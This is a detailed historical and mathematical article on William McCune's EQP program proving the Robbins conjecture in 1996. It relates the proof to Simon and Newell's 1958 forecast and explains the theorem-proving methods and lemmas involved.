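# The 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture and Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast

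## The 1958 forecast and its ten-year deadline

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, forecast that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. This means that any structure that obeys three particular equations also obeys the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not". The question had been open since the 1930s, and some commentators said the proof fulfilled the forecast, decades late.

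A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody has proposed but nobody has proved. Once proved, it is a theorem. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) defines a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom (a starting assumption), an earlier theorem, or a consequence of previous statements by the rules of logic. An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for such a sequence, given the axioms and the statement to prove.

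A theorem-proving program has to search because the rules of logic, like the rules of chess, determine which steps are legal but not which are useful. The program could in principle try every legal sequence, but there are far too many. Heuristic search instead uses rules of thumb to try promising steps first, giving up any guarantee of success for a fair chance of finishing soon.

### The Logic Theorist

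The mathematical part of the forecast was based on one program, the Logic Theorist. Newell and Simon built it with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and first described it in a RAND report of June 1956, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The program dealt with elementary symbolic logic, in which letters stand for statements and a theorem is a formula that is true whatever the letters mean. The three men judged the subject about as difficult as high-school geometry.

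The program mostly worked backward from the formula it had to prove. In an example from Newell and colleagues, that formula was "p implies p". The program first looked for a stored formula that would become this one if other expressions replaced its letters, but found none similar enough. Next it looked for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", since proving A would then prove "p implies p". It found one, but there A was p, which is not true in general, so this attempt failed. Then it tried to build a chain of implications. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it needed only "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

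The Logic Theorist used a similarity test to keep its search small, attempting substitutions in only about a tenth of the stored theorems. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that their main exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes.

Newell and colleagues tested the program on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. They loaded the axioms onto a RAND computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second, then presented the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. The program could reuse theorems it had already proved, and it proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes.

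Two of their findings gave reason to doubt a ten-year forecast. Running time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in a proof. The program also depended on the order in which Whitehead and Russell had arranged their theorems. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, in fifteen minutes with the axioms and one well-chosen earlier theorem, and not at all with the axioms alone. Newell and colleagues compared this to human students, who also do better with hints. But when a theorem is still unproved, nobody has arranged the earlier results that lead to it.

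All 38 theorems had been in print for decades, but one of the program's proofs was new: its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. The program's makers submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, and the journal rejected it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, report the rejection without giving a reason. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* says the journal was "evidently" unwilling to print a machine's work. The journal may in any case have considered a new proof of an elementary theorem too slight to publish.

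### The four predictions

Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), whose members applied mathematics to planning and management. He and Newell published it early the next year in the society's journal as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell 1958). In a headnote, they explained that Simon had spoken but the content was joint, and cited Genesis, where the voice is Jacob's and the hands are Esau's.

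The argument ran as follows. Operations research could so far handle only "well-structured" problems, the kind that people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is not like that. Heuristic programs now opened the way to the rest. In the long extracts that the blog Conversable Economist reprints, Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". He mentioned a program that learned to tell two letters apart, a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one that played decent checkers, several that knew the rudiments of chess, and a machine at the University of Illinois that composed music. He gave the Logic Theorist more room than any of these. Citing these programs and the pace of the research, he made four predictions, each for the next ten years:

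1. A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules shut it out.
2. "[A] digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem."
3. A computer will write music in which critics find considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about such programs.

The second forecast is the one people later compared with EQP's proof. It is harder to score than the first or the third. Chess has a procedure for deciding who is champion, and the music forecast at least names critics as the judges, but Simon did not say who decides whether a theorem is important. "Discover" is also ambiguous. Simon described the Logic Theorist as discovering proofs rather than merely checking them, but he forecast that a computer would discover a theorem. A program that proves somebody else's conjecture has discovered a proof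 but arguably not a theorem.

The idea itself was not eccentric for its time. In June 1958 Boehm (1958), in *The new uses of the abstract*, told readers of *Fortune* magazine that computers had so far contributed little to pure mathematics, but that one might "someday" discover and prove a brand-new theorem. Boehm set no date and did not ask for the theorem to be important. (The same article quotes Herbert Robbins on statistics; it was Robbins's algebra problem that EQP would settle.)

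### Counting the years

The ten-year deadline fell on 14 November 1967 if counted from the talk, or in January or February 1968 if counted from publication. EQP's proof of October 1996 came nearly 39 years after the talk and more than 38 after the paper, but only 28 to 29 years after either deadline. The common phrase "38 years late" is wrong because it counts from the forecast instead of the deadline.

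The four predictions as printed date from November 1957, though Simon may have tried the idea on an earlier audience. The paper's headnote gives that date for the address. When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask for a source, Simon answered that he and Newell had made the prediction at an ORSA meeting in 1957, and pointed to the printed article (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Two sources mistakenly start the ten years in 1956, which would put the deadline in 1966 and make EQP thirty years late. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, a survey of computer proof, acknowledged that most writers cite 1957 but believed that Simon had first made the prediction in 1956, in an inaugural address as president of ORSA. A personal recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki gives the same speech and year.

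### Bellman's letter

Within months, the journal received an objection from Richard Bellman, a mathematician who worked at RAND, as Newell did, and was known for dynamic programming, a method of solving a decision problem stage by stage. His letter to the editor, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, arrived on 20 March 1958, according to the heading in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*. It opened with the four predictions, then recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to those who wanted to be honoured as prophets in their own time and country: "Never make negative predictions." The sarcasm seems aimed at an incentive to make hopeful predictions, which win attention at once but are judged ten years later, when people may have forgotten them.

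Simon and Newell (1958) answered the complaint in the same issue. In *Reply*, they divided it into three charges, that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and addressed each in turn.

Simon had said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". In the passage that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Bellman called it "irresponsible" to apply such terms to machines without carefully stating what they meant. Simon and Newell replied that they had given no special explanation because they used the terms to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". They thus declined to give a definition and committed themselves to a demanding standard. If "discover" also keeps its human sense, a computer has to do whatever earns a mathematician credit for a discovery.

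The charge of being incorrect had to wait for the results.

### What computers had proved before 1996

Work with a computer did produce one new theorem before the deadline, through SAM ("semi-automated mathematics"), a series of five programs from the Applied Logic Corporation in Princeton. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) describes the fifth. A mathematician sat at a screen with a light pen while the program derived consequences from the axioms. The mathematician could halt it, delete formulas that led nowhere, and insert others.

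The theorem concerns lattices, which are sets with two operations, join (a ∨ b) and meet (a ∧ b), that behave much like the union and intersection of sets. A lattice is modular if x ∨ (y ∧ z) = (x ∨ y) ∧ z whenever x lies below z. If a modular lattice has a least element 0 and a greatest element 1, a complement of a is any element whose join with a is 1 and whose meet with a is 0. An element may have several complements, or none. The mathematician Robert Bumcrot had left open whether, in such a lattice, a ∨ b and a ∧ b must have unique complements if each has at least one and a and b have exactly one each.

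They must, and the reason is an equation that the program derived, which its makers named SAM's Lemma. Let r be any complement of a ∨ b, and s any complement of a ∧ b. Then, in the form that the software archive Netlib (1988) gives,

(r ∨ (s ∧ b)) ∧ (r ∨ (s ∧ a)) = r.

The first bracket is always a complement of a, and the second a complement of b. If a and b each have only one complement, both brackets are the same for every choice of r. So r cannot vary either, and a ∨ b has only one complement. The argument for a ∧ b is the same with joins and meets exchanged.

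Bennett and colleagues reported that the mathematician was steering the program through the basic theory of modular lattices, hoping to reach Bumcrot's known results first and perhaps attack the open question later. Much earlier than expected, he noticed that the program had already derived a formula from which the answer followed immediately. His own earlier efforts had not turned up the key steps, and the program could not recognise what its formula implied. They credited the theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V", meaning Francis Oglesby, a member of the project, and the program. The proof they printed came from a later run, which they had guided more directly with hindsight.

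The project period ended on 30 September 1966, more than a year before the deadline. The journal version, *Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Guard, Oglesby and colleagues, 1969), came out in January 1969, after the deadline. Beeson quotes a description of the episode as "widely regarded" as the first new mathematical result found with the help of an automated theorem prover. Proving the lemma is much easier once somebody has stated it. In 1988 an early release of Otter, the general prover that McCune wrote before EQP, proved it in 223 seconds, generating 20,182 statements and keeping 300, according to the log in Netlib's archive.

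The more famous computer proof came in 1976, almost nine years after the deadline. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that countries with a common border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a long list of particular cases, 1,476 by Beeson's count, and a computer checked them. The journal's editors wanted an independent program to confirm the result, and mathematicians argued over whether it counted as a proof. Beeson does not count it towards the forecast, because the computer only carried out calculations that people had set for it and did not look for a proof. The theorem was clearly important, whereas SAM's program had derived the decisive formula for a question that few people outside lattice theory had heard of.

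Theorems first proved by a computer remained rare. Some years after EQP's proof, Beeson still put the number below 100, and added that neither "theorem" nor "computer proof" is precisely defined.

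## The Robbins problem before 1996

A Boolean algebra is a set with two operations, + and n, that behave like "or" and "not". In the simplest useful example, the set has two elements, true and false. The element x + y is true when at least one of x and y is true, and n(x) is the opposite of x. "And" can be defined from these two operations. Since x and y are both true exactly when n(x) and n(y) are both false, x·y can be short for n(n(x) + n(y)).

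Boolean algebras obey many laws, and any textbook has to choose some of them as axioms. Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, lists ten. In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington showed that three are enough. Commutativity, x + y = y + x, means that the order of a sum makes no difference. Associativity means the same for its grouping, so that (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z). The third axiom, now called the Huntington equation, does the rest of the work:

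n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Huntington's title mentions *Principia Mathematica*, the same book from which Newell, Shaw and Simon later took the Logic Theorist's test problems.

Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x (the Robbins equation)

The Robbins equation contains four n's, one fewer than Huntington's equation. A Robbins algebra is any structure that obeys commutativity, associativity and the Robbins equation. For the conjecture, *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) cites no publication by Robbins, only a phone conversation with him on 15 October 1996, five days after EQP found its proof.

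### The easy direction and the hard one

Both equations hold in ordinary Boolean algebra. In the Huntington equation, n(n(x) + y) simplifies to x·n(y), and n(n(x) + n(y)) simplifies to x·y. Their sum is "x and not y, or x and y", which is x. The left side of the Robbins equation simplifies to (x + y)·(x + n(y)), or "x or y, and also x or not y". If both brackets are true, x must be true, because y and n(y) cannot both be true. Conversely, if x is true, both brackets are true, so the left side again equals x.

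So every Boolean algebra is a Robbins algebra. The open question was whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean. The simplifications above don't help answer it, because they use laws that a Robbins algebra might lack. Since Huntington had already derived the Boolean laws from his own equation, it was enough to derive that equation from the three Robbins axioms.

The law of double negation, n(n(x)) = x, shows how much easier Huntington's equation is to use. Write p for n(x), q for n(p) and r for n(q). Four substitutions in the Huntington equation give:

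- x = n(p + q) + n(p + r)
- p = n(q + q) + n(q + r)
- p = n(p + q) + n(q + q)
- q = n(p + r) + n(q + r)

The first two lines add up to the same four terms as the last two, so x + p = p + q. This holds for any x, so replacing x with its negation gives p + q = q + r. The right sides of the first and fourth lines are therefore equal, so x = q, which is double negation. Nobody could find a comparable argument that started from the Robbins equation.

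### Sixty years without an answer

Logicians had long looked for simple sets of axioms for Boolean algebra and other theories. A short list shows which laws are needed to derive the rest, and gives mathematicians less to check when they test whether a new structure is Boolean. The interest was almost wholly theoretical. After the problem was solved, Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentioned a few theoretical applications, about the size of axiom systems, and no practical ones.

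Robbins and Huntington found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The problem then became a favourite of Alfred Tarski, a leading logician at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave it to many of his students and colleagues, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*. The *New York Times*, quoted in Burkhead's *breakthrough in AI* (1996), reported that Tarski also worked on it himself and gave it to visitors. The problem appeared in *Cylindric Algebras*, the 1971 book by Leon Henkin, Donald Monk and Tarski, but remained unsolved.

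Every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean, for a reason that is easy to see from Winker's conditions, described below. Any counterexample to the conjecture would therefore have to be infinite, which made it hard to look for one. A computer could not refute the conjecture by listing small structures.

### Wos's suggestion

Steve Winker heard of the problem in 1979 from his adviser, J. Berman. Winker, a student visiting Argonne, first tried it on a theorem prover, according to Bramhe and Pathak's *Automated Theorem Proving and the Robbins Conjecture* (2020). Larry Wos, an Argonne researcher in automated reasoning, suggested that he take a less direct approach and look for an extra property that, added to the Robbins axioms, would make the algebra Boolean.

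This splits the problem into two tasks. The first is to show that a Robbins algebra with the property is Boolean, and the second is to show that every Robbins algebra has the property. A stronger property makes the first task easier but should be harder to derive, perhaps as hard as the Huntington equation itself.

Double negation is a strong property, and with it the first task takes three lines. Suppose that n(n(x)) = x for every x in some Robbins algebra. Start from the Robbins equation:

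n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Apply n to both sides. On the left there are now two n's in front of the whole expression, and they cancel:

n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x)

This holds for every x, so n(x) can take the place of x throughout. The right side becomes n(n(x)), which is x:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

That is the Huntington equation, so the algebra is Boolean.

Argonne's provers easily showed that other familiar laws would also make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Two were idempotence (x + x = x for every x) and the existence of a zero (an element 0 with x + 0 = x for every x). But these are all conspicuous features of Boolean algebras, and deriving any of them from the Robbins axioms looked about as hard as the original problem.

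### Winker's two conditions

Winker found two much weaker properties that still suffice:

- First Winker condition: there are elements C and D with C + D = C.
- Second Winker condition: there are elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C).

Each condition has to hold only for some elements, not all. The first requires that adding D to some element leaves that element unchanged. Every Boolean algebra meets this condition, since D can be 0. Commutativity and associativity alone do not guarantee it. The positive whole numbers obey both laws, but adding one positive number to another always changes it. Any proof would have to use the Robbins equation to rule out such cases.

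The first condition implies the second, because if C + D = C, then n(C + D) = n(C). The converse did not follow immediately, because nobody had ruled out that two different elements of a Robbins algebra could have the same negation. The second condition is therefore weaker, which makes it easier to derive from the Robbins axioms but harder to prove sufficient.

The first condition also implies that every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean. For any element x of a finite Robbins algebra, the list x, x + x, x + x + x, ... must eventually repeat, so the sum of k copies of x equals the sum of k + m copies for some positive k and m. If C is the sum of k copies and D is the sum of m copies, then C + D = C.

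### The chain of lemmas

A lemma is a result that mathematicians prove mainly for use in proving another. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, arranges Winker's results as a chain of three, in which each lemma after the first depends on the one before:

- Lemma 0: a Robbins algebra is Boolean if C + C = C for some C.
- Lemma 1: a Robbins algebra is Boolean if C + D = C for some C and D.
- Lemma 2: a Robbins algebra is Boolean if n(C + D) = n(C) for some C and D.

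The full proof of Lemma 0 below follows the computer-checked proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Robbins_Conjecture*. It first constructs a zero and then uses it to derive double negation. In a Boolean algebra, "neither C nor not C" is always false, so the natural candidate for a zero is Z = n(C + n(C)). Also let W = n(C + n(C) + n(C)). Each step substitutes particular expressions for x and y in the Robbins equation.

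1. Put C for both x and y. Since C + C = C, the result is n(n(C) + Z) = C.
2. Put n(C) for x and C + n(C) for y. With step 1, this gives n(W + C) = n(C).
3. Put C for x and C + n(C) + n(C) for y. With step 2, this gives n(W + n(C)) = C.
4. Put W for x and C for y. By steps 2 and 3 the left side is n(n(C) + C), which is Z. So W = Z, and step 2 becomes n(C + Z) = n(C).
5. Leave x as it is and put n(C) + Z for y. With step 1, this gives n(n(x + n(C) + Z) + n(x + C)) = x for every x.
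6. Put C + Z for x and C for y. The right side is C + Z. By step 4, the left side is the same as that of step 5 when x is C, so it equals C. Hence C + Z = C.
7. Put x + Z for x and C for y. The right side is x + Z. Since C + Z = C, the left side is the same as that of step 5, so it equals x. Hence x + Z = x for every x, and Z is a zero.

The proof of double negation starts by putting Z for x in the Robbins equation. Adding Z changes nothing, so n(n(y) + n(n(y))) = Z for every y. As before, let p = n(x), q = n(p) and r = n(q). Then n(p + q) and n(q + r) are both Z. Putting p for x and q for y in the Robbins equation gives n(n(p + r)) = p, while putting r for x and p for y gives n(n(p + r)) = r. So p = r, which means that three negations always equal one. By the Robbins equation, every element x is the negation of some element u, so n(n(x)) = n(n(n(u))) = n(u) = x. This establishes double negation,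 and the three-line argument above finishes the proof.

Lemmas 1 and 2 need a further idea, which is to add copies of the same element over and over. Winker's Lemma 3.4 allows this. It starts from the assumption that n(A + n(B)) = E for some A, B and E, and shows that B can grow by A + E without disturbing the equation:

n(A + n(B + A + E)) = E

The proof uses the Robbins equation twice. With A for x and B for y, it gives n(n(A + B) + E) = A. With E for x and A + B for y, it gives n(n(A + B + E) + A) = E, which is the claim. The new equation has the same form as the old one, so the step can be repeated for any number of copies of A + E. TPTP's *ROB011-1*, an entry in a library of test problems for provers, contains only the case of one copy, described there as the base step of an induction. A prover working only with equations about the algebra's elements could handle each step, but a person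 had to combine the steps into a statement about every number of copies.

For Lemma 2, suppose that n(C + D) = n(C), and let V = D + n(D + n(C)). The proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs uses Lemma 3.4 to show that adding two or three copies of V to C leaves n(C) unchanged. A few more substitutions then remove the n and give C + V + V + V = C + V + V. This is the first Winker condition, with C + V + V as C and V as D, so Lemma 1 applies.

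Lemma 1 works in a similar way. From C and D, the proof builds an element F such that the sum of four copies of F equals the sum of three. Adding more copies doesn't change the sum, so the sum of six copies also equals the sum of three. If G = F + F + F, then G + G = G, and Lemma 0 applies.

### Which parts the machines did

Winker proved both conditions sufficient in the early 1980s but did not publish the work until 1990. Later summaries, including Bramhe and Pathak's and McCune's own article in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, tend to say only that he did it by hand. McCune's web page of October 1996 adds that he did so "using insight from theorem prover searches". The shorter description is compatible with this but leaves out the programs' contribution. Winker wrote the proofs after seeing what the provers derived and where they got stuck, so any division of credit between people and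 computers has to account for both.

The programs later proved the lemmas without him. Lemma 0 was a problem in a contest that Ross Overbeek proposed in 1990. The rules barred entrants from adjusting a program's settings for individual problems. In *An Entry in the 1992 Overbeek Theorem-Proving Contest*, Lusk and McCune (1992) reported that Otter proved the lemma in about 98 seconds. The program generated 50,001 statements, kept 4,548 and produced a 62-step proof. Like the hand proof above, this proof reached n(n(x)) = x just before the end. According to McCune, programs proved the first Winker condition sufficient in 1992 and the second in 1996.

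The other half of Wos's plan, deriving one of the two conditions from the Robbins axioms, still remained. Mathematicians and computer scientists kept trying throughout the 1980s and early 1990s, with and without Otter, but McCune saw no significant mathematical progress between Winker's lemmas and October 1996, when EQP derived the second condition.

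## How EQP found the proof in October 1996

McCune wrote EQP, short for "equational prover", because of a weakness in Otter. Otter treated commutativity and associativity as two more equations, so the same sum could appear in many arrangements. A sum of four different terms has 120 arrangements (24 orders times 5 groupings). Bonacina and Stickel, in *In Memory of William W. McCune (1953–2011)*, recall that McCune refused to build the two laws into Otter and instead built them into a separate program for equations only, aimed specifically at the Robbins problem. He regarded EQP as a prototype for himself and a few others.

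### The search loop

EQP looks for a contradiction. For the Robbins problem, McCune gave it the Robbins equation and a denial of the second Winker condition, namely that n(x + y) never equals n(x). The program then derived new equations until one of them contradicted the denial. Bonacina (1998), in *Mechanical proofs of the Levi commutator problem*, describes the search, which repeats five steps:

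1. Choose a pair of stored equations.
2. Combine them by paramodulation, which uses one equation to replace a matching part of the other.
3. Simplify each result with stored equations that turn a larger expression into a smaller one.
4. Discard results that are trivial, redundant or too long.
5. Store the rest, use them to simplify older equations, and choose another pair.

At the start EQP had only the Robbins equation to work with, so it had to combine the equation with a copy of itself. Write the copy in new letters:

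n(n(u + v) + n(u + n(v))) = u

The part n(u + v) has the same form as the whole left side of the original, n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))). The two match if u is n(x + y) and v is n(x + n(y)). With these values the copy becomes:

n(n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) + n(n(x + y) + n(n(x + n(y))))) = n(x + y)

The first term inside the outer n is now the left side of the Robbins equation, so x can replace it:

n(x + n(n(x + y) + n(n(x + n(y))))) = n(x + y)

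This is a new equation that holds in every Robbins algebra. The same pair gives others. Since the order of a sum makes no difference, u and v can exchange values. The original can also match a different part of the copy, n(u + n(v)), if u is n(x + y) and v is x + n(y). The result is a little shorter:

n(x + n(n(x + y) + x + n(y))) = n(x + y)

EQP can skip some of the inferences that would follow. In the last equation, the n(x + y) on the right came from the value given to u. Any replacement inside it would repeat work that EQP could do on the original Robbins equation before combining the two copies. The "basic" restriction on paramodulation therefore blocks replacements inside expressions that an earlier match introduced. According to Hurd, this shrinks the search without making any proof impossible to find.

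### Matching sums

EQP has commutativity and associativity built in, so it can store each sum in one standard form. The drawback is that it needs AC unification, which matches two expressions while ignoring the order and grouping of sums and can produce a very large number of solutions. Hurd gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which has 1,044,569 solutions.

The number is so large because x may be a sum of several pieces. Each piece occurs three times in x + x + x, and its three copies must be shared among y, z, u and v. There are 20 ways to share three identical copies among four places. A solution can use any selection of these 20 ways, with a different piece for each, as long as y, z, u and v all receive something. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 selections, and 4,007 of them leave at least one of the four letters empty. Subtracting these gives Hurd's figure.

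McCune's remedy was a restriction named "super-0", which keeps only the simplest solutions, those from which no piece can be removed. One of them has two pieces, p and q:

x = p + q, y = p + p + p, z = u = v = q

Both sums then contain three p's and three q's. Removing p would leave y empty, and removing q would leave z, u and v empty, so super-0 keeps this solution. Adding a third piece r, with two copies in y and one in z, gives another valid solution, but super-0 rejects it because r is unnecessary. Super-0 keeps only 139 of the 1,044,569 solutions.

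Rejecting matches makes the search incomplete, so it is no longer guaranteed to eventually find a proof if one exists, because the proof might need a rejected match. McCune acknowledges in his Encyclopedia of Mathematics article that the restriction can block every path to a proof, though he found it valuable in practice. It cannot make a false proof look valid, because every remaining match is correct.

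### Length and age

Even with fewer matches, the equations become more numerous and longer. EQP measures each equation's weight, normally by counting its symbols, and deletes any new equation above a limit that the user sets. The Robbins equation has 12 symbols, counting letters and operation signs, and the two equations derived above from matches with n(x + y) on the right have 19 and 17. The limit is another source of incompleteness, since even a short proof may need a long equation.

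Choosing the limit is partly guesswork. Bonacina tried several values on a problem in group theory. With a limit of 20, EQP ran out of inferences to make. With limits of 36, 40 and 48, it ran out of memory, which would normally suggest lowering the limit. But at 49 it found a proof in about 149 seconds, and at 60 it found one in about 60 seconds. She suggested that the lower limits had made EQP discard an equation that would have simplified many others. At 60 it generated about a third as many equations as at 49, even though the rule for keeping them was looser.

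The user also influences the order in which EQP processes pairs. By default, EQP takes the shortest pair first, which can delay a longer equation indefinitely if the program keeps generating short ones. A second setting, inherited from Otter, makes EQP regularly take the oldest pair instead. With a ratio of 4, EQP takes the shortest pair four times and then the oldest pair once. With a ratio of 1, it alternates between the two.

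### The searches of 1996

McCune had already compared many of these options in *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997), the paper that introduced EQP. He tested them on 33 theorems, mostly about structures resembling lattices and groups. The paper also includes EQP's proofs of two known lemmas about Robbins algebras. It still describes the Robbins problem as open, although the book containing it came out after the October proof.

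In February 1996, EQP proved that the second Winker condition implies the first in 12.5 days on a 486 personal computer. A repeat on an RS/6000, an IBM workstation, took 7.2 days. Winker had proved this lemma long before, but nobody had derived the second condition from the Robbins equation before October. Bonacina and Stickel nonetheless call the February lemma the hardest and describe the derivation as relatively easy, which is the reverse of the historical order of difficulty.

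For the open part, McCune ran a series of searches, varying the length limit and the order of selection, with and without super-0 and the basic restriction. According to his article in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the proof came after fourteen searches of several days each, about five weeks of processor time in total.

The successful search ended on 10 October 1996. It used the basic restriction, super-0, selection by pairs with a ratio of 1, and a weight limit of 70. McCune reports that it ran for about 8 days on an RS/6000 and needed roughly 30 megabytes of memory. EQP had derived the second Winker condition, and Winker's lemma supplied the rest of the proof.

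McCune could not have led EQP to the proof step by step, because he did not know the proof beforehand. But in *Well-behaved search and the Robbins problem* (McCune, 1997) he wrote that solving the problem was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) reproduces the passage, in which McCune explains that the user made many runs, looked at the output, adjusted the settings and ran the program again to achieve a "well-behaved search". Several of the searches succeeded, so the result did not depend on one lucky combination of settings.

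He therefore did more than type in the problem, but he did not direct the proof. He had designed the program with this problem in mind, gave it a goal that Winker had already shown to be sufficient, and judged from the output whether a search was going well. The program chose the individual equations and found the matches between them.

### The proof in the 1997 paper

The proof that McCune published in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 1997 is simpler than the one from October, and it came from a different search. It derives the first Winker condition, C + D = C, with

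C = x + x and D = n(n(x + x + x) + x)

The companion page to McCune's paper *Solution of the Robbins Problem* labels the search "m5-50". The first condition is enough on its own, so this proof does not need Winker's lemma about the second. The same search also derived the Huntington equation directly, without any of Winker's lemmas.

In an ordinary Boolean algebra D is always zero, because x + x + x equals x and n(n(x) + x) means "x and not x". The difficulty is to prove that x + x + D = x + x without assuming any Boolean law that a Robbins algebra might lack.

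The proof below follows the lemmas in *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Wampler-Doty, 2010), a version checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. It puts in particular expressions from the start, which makes the equations shorter. Write 2x for x + x, 3x for x + x + x, and so on. Also let q = n(3x), so that D = n(q + x), and let p = n(D + 5x). With its letters changed and its terms reordered, the Robbins equation is:

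n(n(a + b) + n(n(a) + b)) = b

Each row of the table comes from substituting particular expressions for a and b in this equation, then simplifying the result with the definitions and any earlier steps listed.

| Step | a | b | Earlier steps used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | x | none | n(n(4x) + D) = x |
| 2 | 4x | D | 1 | n(n(D + 4x) + x) = D |
| 3 | D + 4x | x | 2 | n(p + D) = x |
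| 4 | p + D | 2x | 3 | n(n(p + D + 2x) + q) = 2x |
| 5 | p + D + 2x | q | 4 | n(n(p + q + D + 2x) + 2x) = q |
| 6 | 3x | D + 2x | none | n(p + n(q + D + 2x)) = D + 2x |
| 7 | q + D + 2x | p | 6 | n(n(p + q + D + 2x) + D + 2x) = p |
| 8 | n(p + q + D + 2x) + 2x | D | 5, 7 | n(p + n(q + D)) = D |
| 9 | q + D | p | 8 | n(n(p + q + D) + D) = p |
| 10 | p + D | q | 3 | n(n(p + q + D) + D) = q |

Steps 9 and 10 have the same left side, so p = q. Now replace p with q in steps 4 and 6. Their left sides also become the same, so their right sides are equal:

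2x = D + 2x

This is the first Winker condition, and Lemma 1 completes the proof.

No step is difficult to check, but it is hard to know that 3x, 5x and D are worth considering. In Wampler-Doty's version, as in the search, general equations come first and the multiples of x appear later. One of the general equations has four variables and a total of 41 letters and operation signs, more than three times as many as the Robbins equation. EQP would have discarded it with a length limit of 40.

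Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, report that EQP generated 49,548 equations and made 2,612,977 rewriting attempts. They attribute these counts to a run that took 8 days and 30 megabytes, which are the figures for the October search. However, they also say that this run produced the 13-line derivation of C + D = C, which came from a different search, m5-50. It is therefore uncertain which search the counts describe. In either case, almost none of the equations that EQP generated ended up in the proof.

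### Checking the proof

A program that searches for proofs is complicated, and an error in it could produce a false proof. McCune therefore had the prover write out a proof object, a record detailed enough for a much simpler program to verify every step. People can then inspect this small checker instead of trusting the prover.

EQP could not yet produce proof objects. AC unification also made its steps hard to check, because a single match could hide many rearrangements of a sum. McCune therefore used EQP's proof to guide Otter to a proof of the same result that used commutativity and associativity as explicit equations. Otter produced the proof object, and the small program verified it. Winker's lemmas went through the same process, so the check covered the whole argument from the Robbins equation to Boolean algebra. Other people then checked the proof by hand and with several independent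 programs.

Some researchers later tried to make the proof easier to understand. Fitelson's *Using Mathematica to Understand the Computer Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (1998) explained the steps with a commercial program for symbolic mathematics. *The Robbins problem*, a paper comparing computer proofs with human ones, rewrote the argument in a new notation so that readers could fill in the details themselves.

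Bernd Ingo Dahn published a revision of the proof in the *Journal of Algebra* in 1998. In Grabowski's presentation (*Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, 2001), Dahn's version abbreviates n(n(x) + y) as δ(x, y). The Robbins equation then becomes δ(x + y, δ(x, y)) = y, which hides many of the nested n's. Like the October search, this proof reaches the second Winker condition. With E = n(n(x) + x), the two elements in that condition are C = E + 3x and D = E + x. Grabowski combined Dahn's work with McCune's lemmas in a full proof for Mizar, a system that checks mathematics written in a formal language.

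In June 2002, Veroff posted a single Otter derivation of the Huntington equation in *Robbins Algebra*, with an input file for checking it. He believed that all earlier presentations had been sequences of separate proofs, although McCune's companion page already listed the direct proof from m5-50.

These versions made the argument easier to read and trust, but McCune wrote in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics that every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's. He added that mathematicians and logicians had studied those proofs carefully but had gained little insight into the problem.

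## Did the proof fulfil the forecast? The dispute since 1996

The *New York Times* reported EQP's proof on its front page on 10 December 1996, two months after the search ended. Gina Kolata wrote, in the opening that Beeson quotes, that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", and that it gave computers their first "toehold into pure mathematics". Larry Wos told the paper that the proof was a sign of "reasoning power". Robbins, then 81, said he was thrilled, according to Obermiller (1997) in a *University of Chicago Magazine* profile of Wos.

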